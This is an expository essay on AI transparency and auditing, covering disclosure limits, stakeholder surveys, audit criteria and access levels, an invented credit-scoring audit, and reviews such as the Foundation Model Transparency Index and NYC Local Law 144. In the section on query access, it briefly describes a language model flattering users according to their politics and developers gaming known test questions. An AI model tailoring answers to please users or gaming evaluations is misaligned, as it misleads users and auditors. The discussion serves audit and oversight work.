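Several limits of transparency apply to the technical file. An organisation can release so much that it buries important facts, either by accident or on purpose while complying with a disclosure rule. Ananny and Crawford give the example of an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them, leaving the recipient to search hundreds of reams of paper. The file also describes the system at one point in time, so if the vendor retrains the model in June, a description from May may no longer fit.

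Even complete access to a system may not be enough to understand it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, engineers who could inspect the whole system could not say exactly where the fault was. A regulator who obtained the vendor's code and data could have the same difficulty.

Transparency also relies on someone being able to shame, punish or overrule the organisation that discloses, even when everyone understands the disclosure. Suppose the applicant learns that the bank refused her because it wrongly recorded a missed payment. If the bank has no appeals process and no regulator will act, she knows the reason but still has no loan. Ananny and Crawford add that transparency often leaves individuals to find and interpret the information themselves, as if they were comparing products in a shop.

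"Seeing without Knowing" proposes looking across a system as well as inside it, to see how the code, people and institutions work together. At a bank that uses a model to score loan applicants, an investigator would ask what loan officers do with a score of 574 and whether anyone has ever overridden a score, neither of which can be learned from the model's parameters.

The objection is strongest against ISO/IEC 22989's definition for systems, which a vendor can meet without informing anybody. It is weaker against Article 13, which requires that the deployer understand the system. Ananny and Crawford accept that seeing a system's inner workings can provide insight and that accountability may require access to code, but they deny that access is enough. Their paper is a conceptual argument based on history and examples, so it shows how disclosure can fail but not how often it does.

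A common reply is that the 200-page file is meant for the regulator's engineers, who may need that much detail, while the applicant gets the two-line letter. *IEEE P7001* argues that no single property of a system could meet every stakeholder's needs, and all seven documents in the Genovesi comparison accept some version of this.

This reply works only if the expert readers exist. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Sending the file to the right audience protects the applicant if an engineer reads page 143, doubts the 4% and has the authority to demand a new test, but not if the regulator stores it unread.

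### What users, builders and policymakers want

The reply also assumes that these audiences have different needs. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption for generative AI with a preregistered survey. The survey ran from October 2025 to April 2026 and covered 250 end users, 94 builders (developers and product staff) and 56 policymakers.

Participants rated the importance of 13 transparency features, including source citations, confidence indicators, privacy policies and independent audits. They also reported whether an AI tool they had used recently or regularly offered each one. To calculate the gap between importance and availability, the researchers converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. If a group gave audits an average importance of 80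 and half of its members said audits were available, the gap would be 30.

| | End users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0 to 100) | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Average availability | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Average gap | 36 | 19 | 23 |
| Say current practices reflect their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The paper's text gives slightly smaller gaps of 35, 17 and 22, but the pattern is the same. The groups valued transparency about equally but differed in how much they thought they were getting. All three most wanted AI tools to be accurate and to protect their privacy. Builders were more likely than end users to want to understand how a tool works, and policymakers cared more than the others about knowing that AI had produced something.

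These results weaken the usual version of the reply, because the groups' aims were more alike than it implies. They also count against giving laypeople only a short explanation, since end users also rated governance features such as independent audits as important. In a focus group of about 20 end users, one participant wanted to know who would hold AI companies responsible for the data they keep. The loan applicant might likewise want to know whether anyone had audited the scoring system, even if she would never read the audit.

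The reply is stronger on the form of information. Few end users knew of system cards, the documents in which developers describe a system's tests and limitations. Those who did rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. This is also the failure that Ananny and Crawford describe, because the developers had published the information but most users were no better informed.

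The information people wanted also changed with the task. When participants imagined a low-stakes question, all three groups favoured sources, explanations and confidence indicators. When end users imagined asking about their health, the share who wanted to know the limits on a tool's use rose from 12% to 44%. When builders imagined choosing a model, the share who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77%. A loan officer might similarly want the reasons for a score when reviewing one applicant and error rates when helping the bank choose a vendor, so a standard that assigns information by job title would not account for the change in needs.

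Smith and colleagues interpret the gaps as a sign that builders have more power over which features exist. The data fit that reading, but also simpler ones. Participants reported on whichever tool they used, so builders may have used better-documented products, or may just have known where to look. The gap scores are also rough, because they subtract a percentage from a rating. They exclude people who didn't know whether a feature was available, which for independent audits was 121 of the 400.

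The sample limits how far the results generalize. The researchers recruited policymakers mainly through personal contacts, and only 12 participants came from the poorest group of countries. The survey was also about tools that people choose to use, but the loan applicant didn't choose the scoring system. She wants to contest a decision, which is a different need from deciding whether to trust a chatbot's answer.

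### One definition or several

A shared definition would prevent some disputes. If the bank's contract requires a "transparent" system, the vendor can deliver 200 pages and cite ISO/IEC 22989, while the bank expected reasons it could give applicants. Genovesi and colleagues argue that the variety of definitions makes it harder for stakeholders to understand one another, and that the AI Act can't work well unless its main terms are defined exactly and turned into concrete requirements. ISO/IEC argues similarly for the common terminology in its taxonomy.

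*IEEE P7001* argues that there may be no universally acceptable definition of any ethical value. Smith and colleagues fear that a single standard would suit the most powerful group and make it seem that companies had achieved transparency. They prefer to call AI labeling laws "disclosure" laws because labels are a small part of what people want. About a third of policymakers prioritized knowing that something is AI-generated, compared with 13% to 15% of end users and builders.

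The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Genovesi and colleagues want shared terms, while Smith and colleagues mainly oppose giving everyone the same features and documents. Smith and colleagues warn against treating their finding of common goals as support for a uniform standard, but that finding is at least mild evidence that one definition could serve all three groups. The definition could require information to be true, and require anyone who calls a system transparent to specify what is transparent and to whom. Separate rules could then set out what applicants, banks and auditors receive. The vendor could still cite the technical file to call its system transparent to auditors, but not to call it transparent to the applicant.

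Getting a committee to agree on demanding wording is the harder problem. ISO/IEC 12792 ended up with a weaker definition than the London workshop had proposed, so a single definition agreed by a committee could be weaker than several of those it replaced.

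## How an auditor tests a transparency claim

A vendor advertises its credit-scoring system as "transparent", and the bank that uses it hires an auditor to check. The auditor first has to choose a definition of transparency, and that choice may determine the result. For example, a technical file that no loan officer understands can pass under ISO/IEC 22989 and fail under Article 13 of the EU's AI Act.

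### From a definition to a finding

Suppose the bank and the auditor choose Article 13, under which the bank must be able to interpret the system's output. They then need a criterion specific enough for evidence to contradict it. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) let auditors take criteria from laws, standards or an organisation's own policies. Here the criterion might be that at least 80% of the bank's loan officers, with the instructions in front of them, can explain what a score of 580 means and name a group of applicants for whom scores are less reliable.

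The Act doesn't set the 80% figure, so the auditor and the bank have to agree on it, preferably before the test. If they wait until afterwards, they may settle on whatever figure the officers achieved.

Next the auditor decides what evidence would satisfy the criterion. ISO (2026) defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the criteria and verifiable. The vendor's assurance that customers like the manual would be hard to verify. A dated copy of the instructions and written answers from loan officers the auditor picked at random would be better evidence.

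The auditor tests 30 officers, and 21 (70%) answer correctly, which is below the target. In a large bank, though, that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 52% to 83%. A careful auditor would conclude that the evidence doesn't show that the officers meet the criterion, but would have to test more of them before concluding that they fail it. According to the 2018 edition of the guidelines, which ISO has now replaced, audits rely on samples because time and resources are finite, and the sampling affects how far anyone can trust the conclusions.

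A precise criterion can still measure the wrong thing. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) calls this a problem of construct validity and cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, a vendor that heard about the test could print the meaning of a score of 580 in bold on the first page. The auditor could guard against this by asking about a different score each time.

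Confidence also depends on how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of the most advanced AI developers. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and accept most of the company's statements. At the second, they work for months and rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. The third involves access to everything for years, and the fourth is meant to catch deliberate deception. Neither of the top two levels was feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

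Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lowest level of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which a small credit-scoring vendor would be unlikely to pay. But following their advice on reporting costs little. An audit report should state the level of assurance and the assumptions behind it, and a finding should lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The finding about the loan officers, for instance, would apply only to the edition of the instructions they were given.

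### Internal, customer and independent audits

ISO distinguishes three types of audit by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the vendor audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf. In a second-party audit, the auditor is an organisation with an interest in the vendor, such as the bank that is its customer. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body, such as a certifier or a regulator.

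Internal auditors usually have the most access, but Mökander and colleagues warn that they may collude with the people they audit, and that managers can ignore findings that threaten the business. External auditors are more credible but have less access. The bank falls between the two. It can write audit rights into the purchase contract, but once it has built its lending around the product, it may be reluctant to find faults in it.

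An auditor's independence also depends on who pays for the audit, which is often the company being audited. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

None of these auditors works for the applicant. A consumer group could try an adversarial audit, Mökander and colleagues' term for one that needs no help from the vendor. The group might compare the bank's decisions on several hundred volunteers, but it would probably see only acceptances and refusals, not scores. Mökander and colleagues prefer collaborative audits because the vendor has expertise that the auditor needs. Collaboration is a sensible way to find honest mistakes, but an auditor who depends on the vendor is less likely to notice what the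 vendor leaves out.

The wording of a vendor's brochure can indicate who checked its transparency claim. In the terminology of ISO's transparency taxonomy (2025), a company that attests to its own conformity issues a declaration, while certification comes from a third party. There is no equivalent term for a customer's attestation.

### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues propose separate audits of governance, the model and the application. Their proposal is for large language models, which one company develops and many others build into products. In the loan example, it would apply to the language model that the vendor uses to read payslips.

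A governance audit examines the model's developer, including its management, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. A model audit tests the trained model before anyone builds it into a product. An application audit checks that the finished product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended, and it tracks the product's effects on people before and after release.

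Each audit produces information for the others. If the model audit shows that the model misreads handwritten payslips, auditors can check in the application audit whether the credit-scoring vendor took this into account, and in the governance audit whether the developer has a way to learn of such problems from its customers.

These layers look like the organisation, the model and the system, but they match only loosely:

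- **Governance audits** cover the technology's developer, so the bank's cut-off and its policy on overriding scores fall outside them. Mökander and colleagues considered auditing downstream companies' governance too, but thought it impractical because there are so many. This is less of an obstacle in lending, where regulators already supervise banks. The full report also normally goes to the developer's management, so a developer could pass without being open to outsiders.
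- **Model audits** would test at least performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. A neural network that nobody can follow could do well on all of them. The list is open, so an auditor could add simulatability, but a pass on the original four is no evidence of model-level transparency.
- **Application audits** are the closest to system transparency, because they cover the whole product and whether it respects the model's known limitations. But they mainly concern legality and impact. A lawful product with good effects could still come with poor documentation.

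### Certification and conformity assessment

The bank may be able to rely on checks others have already made, such as certification of the vendor's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. This certification covers how the vendor runs its AI work, not the product itself.

Certifiers have also had international rules to follow since July 2025. ISO/IEC 42006, by ISO (2025), supplements the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. It has clauses on conflicts of interest, staff competence, surveillance after certification, and suspending or withdrawing a certificate. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) links the specific competence criteria to the certification market being new. An annex governs how long an audit should take, which in the final draft, by ISO (2025), depended partly on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle.

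These rules make it less likely that a certifier issues a certificate after only a brief visit to the vendor. ISO treats product certification as a separate scheme with its own standard, although a product certifier can use the management certificate to avoid repeating tests. The bank should therefore ask whether the certifier follows ISO/IEC 42006 and, even if it does, ask for the error rates.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before selling it, by one of two routes. Under Annex VI, known as internal control, the provider's own staff check the quality management system, the technical documentation and whether the development process matches that documentation. Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an outside organisation designated by a member state, assesses the quality management system and the documentation.

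Article 43 prescribes internal assessment for every use in Annex III except biometrics, so a credit-scoring vendor assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The harmonised standard on transparency is still missing, which lets the vendor decide for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means and then conclude that it has complied. Providers of some biometric systems must go to a notified body when they can't rely on harmonised standards, but credit-scoring vendors don't have to. The Commission can extend the notified-body requirement to credit scoring later.

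Regulators can still check the vendor's work after the sale, and the financial supervisor will normally do this for systems that banks use in lending. To make these checks easier, Bisconti and Galisai suggest a standard portfolio that supports every claim with a test report or process record and includes an index linking the evidence to the legal provisions. They also suggest that providers list what they haven't yet tested, which might be the most useful part of the portfolio for the bank.

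### Catalogues of checks

An assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS gives auditors a more detailed starting point. The institute published it in German in 2021 and later in English. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

For each risk, the developer first judges whether the possible harm is low, medium or high. Low-risk areas need no further work. For the others, the developer sets targets, measurable ones where possible, and documents its measures for the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the system's operation. It then argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. The last step is to weigh the dimensions against each other, since publishing more about the training data, for example, could weaken data protection.

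The transparency dimension treats users and affected people separately from experts. It also covers whether outsiders can audit the system and whether it stays transparent after later changes. A refused applicant counts as an affected person, but the developer sets the targets. The credit-scoring vendor could aim for 90% of refused applicants to be able to name the main reason for their score, or it could aim only to include an explanation somewhere in the bank's app. An auditor should assess the target before checking whether the vendor reached it.

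*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the law's obligations into 11 requirements, divides those into 48 smaller ones, and attaches 66 checks. Each check is either a test of how the system behaves or a control, meaning a review of a process, document or safeguard.

The eight checks for transparency consist of two tests and six controls. One test verifies that the system uses a recognised technique to explain its outputs understandably, and the other looks for visual tools that highlight the relevant parts of the input. The controls cover model cards, datasheets, notices that people are dealing with AI, disclaimers about limitations, communication of risks, and plain language. Logs are covered under accountability and record-keeping instead.

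An auditor could complete these checks at the bank in a few days without asking a loan officer to interpret a score, even though Article 13 is meant to ensure that the people using a system can interpret its output. The test of explanations shows only that the system produces them, not that they match what the model did. Highlighting parts of the input is useful for an X-ray, but less so for a credit score calculated from three numbers.

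Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the mapping with a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on vehicles. The illustration isn't an audit of that system. The example's transparency entries cover explanation tools, model cards, datasheets and an AI notice, which is planned only for future deployments. They don't cover disclaimers, risk communication or plain language. Some checks have different numbers in the example and the main mapping. M4.4, for instance, is datasheets in one and model cards in the other, so an auditor who cites a check should give its name. Buscemi and colleagues invite others to extend the list.

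### What queries, weights and documents can establish

An auditor's access to a system limits what the audit can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only enter inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings. White-box access gives the auditor the full model, including its weights, and allows the auditor to retrain it. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

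Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" for the fullest access, which extends to staff and facilities, so a contract that promises "white-box access" should state what the auditor can access.

| Access | What the auditor could find out about the score | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How many points a missed payment costs the invented applicants the auditor tries | How the system treats combinations nobody tried, and how it calculates the score |
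| Weights | How many inputs and steps the calculation has | Who set the cut-off, and whose loans the vendor trained the model on |
| Documents and staff | Where the data came from, what the vendor's tests found, and what loan officers do with a score | Whether the live system behaves as the documents describe |

How much an auditor can learn from queries depends on the model. The simple formula from the earlier example uses the age of the applicant's accounts, her debt ratio and her missed payments. Testing every combination of whole years from 0 to 40, whole percentages from 0 to 100 and missed payments from 0 to 12 takes 41 × 101 × 13 = 53,833 queries. At a thousand queries a second, the auditor can finish in less than a minute.

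A model with 14 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10<sup>14</sup> combinations, and testing them all at 1,000 queries per second would take more than 3,000 years. The auditor therefore has to test a sample, which may leave out an unusual group of applicants. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor generally can't guarantee anything about such a system from a finite number of queries without further assumptions.

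An auditor could not establish that the model is simulatable even from the complete set of 53,833 scores, because a large neural network that had learned the formula perfectly would return the same ones. The auditor has to inspect the model's internals to tell whether it is the formula or such a network.

Casper and colleagues have other objections to relying on queries. An auditor who can only query a system can't examine one component separately, such as a filter that changes the model's output. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. Explanations based only on inputs and outputs often misidentify causes, and a company can manipulate them to make a harmful decision look harmless.

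One example is a language model that may tell users what they want to hear. By querying the model, an auditor can only collect cases in which it didn't flatter a conservative or a liberal. Showing that the model's internal representations don't distinguish conservatives from liberals would be stronger evidence that it doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics. An auditor could use the same method to check whether a credit-scoring network infers applicants' ages from their other details.

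The case for giving auditors access to a model's internals is stronger on what access makes possible than on how much auditors would find with it. Researchers are still developing many of the methods for interpreting those internals, so an auditor who gets the weights of a large network may not be able to do much with them.

An auditor who reads the vendor's files but never runs the product can report only on the files. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that queries should be the minimum, because they provide evidence about the specific system under audit and work whatever is inside it. It goes too far in calling the results guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice, since a vendor could recognise the auditor's account and treat it differently. The two papers are still compatible, because query access can be necessary without being sufficient.

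### Secrecy and security

Vendors have reasons to resist deeper access, including the risks of fraud, harm to borrowers' privacy, and a competitor copying a leaked model. Some companies also deny that auditors need to look inside the model. Google claimed, while lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, that there would always be better ways to verify performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Google may often be right when an auditor is testing a claim about error rates, but performance testing cannot show that a person can follow the model.

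Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** Auditors run their analyses on the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. They could also develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and then have the vendor run them on the real ones.
- **Physical:** Auditors work on the vendor's premises in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors already work on site at nuclear facilities.
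- **Legal:** Contracts and professional rules bind auditors to secrecy and bar conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

None of these safeguards is complete. An interface may reveal enough intermediate results for someone to reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over individual requests. They are also unsure whether contracts would restrain visiting auditors as effectively as they restrain employees. But AI companies routinely hire from each other, and a former employee may carry more secrets to a competitor than an auditor would.

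The AI Act gives regulators access in stages. Providers must give them the documentation and the datasets, through a remote interface where appropriate. Regulators can demand source code only if they need it to assess compliance and their other checks have proved insufficient. This protects the provider's secrets fairly well but slows the investigation.

The public will usually see less than the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary or redacted version. The applicant then has to trust the auditor instead of the vendor. For that to be an improvement, the summary should at least disclose the auditor's access and methods, as Casper and colleagues recommend.

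### One audit of four claims

Suppose the vendor sells the three-input formula, 620 + 3*a* − 2*d* − 40*m*, and an independent auditor has the access needed to test four claims. The bank claims to be transparent about how it uses the scores. The vendor claims that its system is transparent and that its model is simulatable and decomposable. The criteria and results in this example are invented.

To test the claim that the bank is transparent as an organisation, the auditor starts from ISO/IEC 22989's definition for organisations and turns the word "appropriate" into specific requirements. Every refusal letter must disclose that software scored the applicant, give the cut-off and explain how to appeal, and the bank must announce any change to the cut-off within 30 days. The auditor draws 60 refusals at random from the bank's database, rather than letting the bank choose them, and compares the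 log of cut-off changes with the announcement dates on the website.

All 60 letters in the sample comply. A sample of that size would include at least one defective letter about 95% of the time if 5% of the bank's letters were defective, but more often than not it would include none if only 1% were. The claim still fails, because the log shows that the bank raised the cut-off in March and announced it in June. One late announcement is enough to break the criterion, so this finding doesn't depend on statistics.

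The auditor tests the claim "the system is transparent" against ISO/IEC 22989's definition for systems and adds the condition that the information must be true. The vendor must have told the bank the system's purpose, limitations, data sources and error rates before delivery, and a new test must confirm the error rates. The evidence is the dated manual, the vendor's test data and a new run of the system.

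According to the manual, the system underrates 4% of reliable borrowers under 25. The auditor runs it on 1,000 borrowers of that age who repaid their loans, and 90 score below the cut-off. That is 9%, with a plausible range of about 7% to 11%, so the manual's figure is too low. Querying the system revealed the error, but the auditor needed the vendor's test records to find its cause, which was that the original test left out people with short credit histories.

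**The model is simulatable.** Lipton's definition does not specify how long a "reasonable" time is, so the auditor sets the criterion that at least 90% of loan officers can calculate a score by hand within five minutes and match the live system's result. To reach the usual 95% confidence, the auditor needs 29 randomly chosen officers to all succeed. A group of 28 is too small because, if exactly 90% of officers could do it, all 28 would succeed slightly more than 5% of the time.

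All 29 officers use the formula in the manual and calculate 574 for the applicant. The live system returns 559, because an update added a penalty for late fees that the manual doesn't mention. The officers have simulated a model the bank no longer uses. The new formula may be just as easy to work through, but the auditor can't confirm the claim until the officers have tried it. This is why Brundage and colleagues have auditors verify, from their second assurance level upwards, that the model they examine is the one in use.

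To support a claim that the model is decomposable, the vendor has to supply a sentence for each input, parameter and calculation stating what it means, and a credit analyst from outside the company has to confirm each sentence against the code. The model has few enough parts that the auditor can check them all instead of a sample.

The failure is in the input called "debt ratio". The vendor's code calculates the applicant's debts as a share of her income, then adds an index bought from a data broker. Nobody at the vendor can explain what the index measures, so an officer who sees a "debt ratio" of 12 can still do the arithmetic but can't say what the 12 means.

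In this audit, all four claims run into trouble for unrelated reasons. Different banks and vendors could produce almost any other combination:

| Bank and product | Organisation | System | Simulatable | Decomposable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open bank with a large neural network and only a sales brochure | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A silent bank with a large neural network and an accurate, complete manual | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
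| A silent bank with a three-input formula, no manual and inputs that nobody can explain | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A silent bank with a linear model of 3,000 plainly named inputs and no manual | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| An open bank with a three-input formula, plain names and an accurate manual | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Each of the four claims passes in at least one case where the other three fail, so passing one doesn't guarantee passing another. The open bank with the plain formula passes all four, so passing one doesn't rule out passing the others either. An auditor therefore has to test each claim separately.

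This result depends on Lipton's definition of simulatability. Under the stricter definition by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, the formula with unexplained inputs would fail both tests. If the audit report doesn't name the definition, the bank can't tell whether "simulatable" means that its loan officers will understand the inputs or only that they can calculate the result.

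## What audits and scored reviews have found

Most published reviews of AI transparency cover much less than the invented audit of the bank and its vendor, with its four claims. Many reviewers have no contract with the organisation they study and can check only what it publishes. Public auditors can often see documents and interview staff, but they tend to treat transparency as one item among many, so readers may learn little about it from their headline figures.

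### Scores for the developers of large models

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, which EU law calls general-purpose AI models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on one flagship model each. It uses "transparency" to mean public access to information and "openness" to mean public access to at least the model's weights.

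The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as training data, computing power and cost.
- 30 "model" indicators cover the model's properties, capabilities, risks and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover how people use the model and how the company monitors it.

Some indicators concern the system, such as the size of the training data. Others concern the organisation, such as its whistleblower policy or a chart of the staff who build the model. The total score covers both kinds of transparency, and the staff chart counts as much as the size of the data.

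Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers compiled reports from public documents with the help of an AI agent. The agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, but it also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so people had to check its results. Two researchers then independently scored every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their first scores, and the average score rose by almost ten points as a result.

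A company can earn some points without disclosing the fact in question. If only its cloud provider knows how much energy the training used, the company gets the point by saying so and naming the provider. It also generally gets the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company is clear about the contract, but it gets no point for simply refusing to disclose. Anthropic described the information as proprietary for 27 indicators, and Google argued that exact computing figures could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods.

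The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while every other company scored below 50. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The paper gives two scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28), but only the higher ones fit the reported average.

Companies disclosed much more about their rules for users than about how they built their models. On average, they earned 69% of the points for acceptable use policies and 15% of the points for training data properties. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

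Twelve companies published tests of their model's capabilities, but only two released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had been trained on the answer.

The scores measure how much companies disclose, not whether the disclosures are true. IBM disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, but the scoring method has no step for checking IBM's accounts. A high score also doesn't mean that anyone can understand the model. That IBM model has eight billion parameters, far too many for a person to simulate. A person could simulate the credit-scoring vendor's three-input formula, but it would score badly if the vendor published nothing about it.

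Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that left the work to the researchers. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies used the reports to release new information, and that secretive companies were less likely to write one. They found a much smaller gap, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on what a company has already made public, such as a change log. This suggests that the reporting method accounts for a good part of the overall difference.

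### Comparing the index across years

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI announced the results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, but acknowledged in the text that the criteria had changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues introduced 55 new ones and modified, split or merged older ones to make the other 36. They also made several indicators stricter and assessed a different set of companies.

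The rise from 2023 to 2024 is also hard to interpret. The indicators were the same in both years, but in 2024 companies could submit reports containing previously unpublished information.

Comparing one company's disclosures about the same fact from year to year is safer. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither disclosed the equivalent fact in 2025. Meta went from giving the type and number of its chips to giving only the type. These companies became less open about particular facts, but the examples don't show that transparency across the industry fell by 17 points.

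Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their model weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. It would apply if the bank used software to rank candidates for a loan officer job in the city, but not when the bank scores loan applicants. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias.

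An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The main result is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

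The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool. The law requires disclosure of one property of the system, and a rejected candidate can't learn from the ratio why the tool ranked her low.

Two auditors could also reach different ratios for the same tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors may exclude past data, such as data from a particular period, as long as the choice is made public. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups among the law's remaining problems. They work for Eticas, which has built software for complying with the law, so they know the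 audits well but have a commercial interest in them.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for published audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, under 5% of employers in each case. These figures aren't compliance rates, because an employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may think its tool is exempt, or may be breaking the law. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool.

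The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is supposed to tell these employers apart. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how well it did this. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews.

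These figures are stronger evidence about the department than about employers. The 17 instances were only potential breaches, and 32 companies are too few to establish a rate for the whole city. The department also had trouble detecting breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). A candidate who doesn't know that software screened her has no reason to complain, so an employer that hides everything may face less risk of enforcement than one that publishes a flawed audit.

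Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) had much better access than the student investigators. It published a framework for auditing algorithms in *Understanding algorithms* (2021), then used it to assess nine algorithms at nine public bodies. The full report is *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022).

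The report distinguishes technical transparency, which means that an algorithm's owner can explain how it works, from procedural transparency, which means that the owner can account for how the algorithm came about and for its results. The framework's questions on transparency include:

- Has the body published the model, and the data or a description of it?
- Does it tell outsiders what the algorithm can and can't do?
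- Are the algorithm's logic, data and consequences clear to the people affected?
- Does a public privacy policy cover the data and algorithms?

The bodies submitted documents and explained how they limited each risk, and the auditors interviewed staff. At least two auditors judged whether each safeguard worked and how much risk remained. An algorithm failed the framework if the remaining risk was high on any of the most important elements.

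Three of the nine algorithms passed, but the result covers more than transparency. The report's summary lists 12 important elements, including bias, backups and control over who can change the software. Only one, the privacy policy, is directly about informing the public. The report separately names five bodies that published privacy information about specific algorithms, and they are not the same as the bodies whose algorithms passed.

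| Algorithm | Passed the framework | Named as publishing algorithm-specific privacy information |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on welfare payments | Yes | Yes |
| Addresses for traffic fines | Yes | No |
| State pensions | No | Yes |
| Housing benefit | No | Yes |
| Pandemic support for businesses | No | Yes |
| Crime forecasts | No | No |
| Search for earlier registrations of migrants | No | No |
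| Quality of passport photos | No | No |

The bodies responsible for pensions, housing benefit and business support failed mainly because of weak IT controls. They couldn't show that only authorised staff could access or change their algorithms. Weak controls also affect transparency, because an unauthorised change could make a published description of an algorithm false.

Technical transparency was rarely a problem. The auditors could inspect the models and explain in outline how they worked. Seven of the nine algorithms were technically simple, such as decision trees and programs that match records, so this finding is weak evidence about large neural networks. The Court chose the algorithms partly for their risk and warns against generalizing from them to the government as a whole.

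The exception was the software that checks passport photos. The responsible agency had outsourced it without clear agreements in the contract. The agency didn't know which variables the software used and couldn't check whether it still worked properly.

Four of the algorithms could approve applications automatically, and an official reviewed applications that didn't meet all the conditions. The Court found that applicants were told the logic behind a decision, for example in a letter, and could object to the decision. This finding is the closest to the refused loan applicant's situation. But the evidence came from the public bodies, so it doesn't show whether applicants understood the letters.

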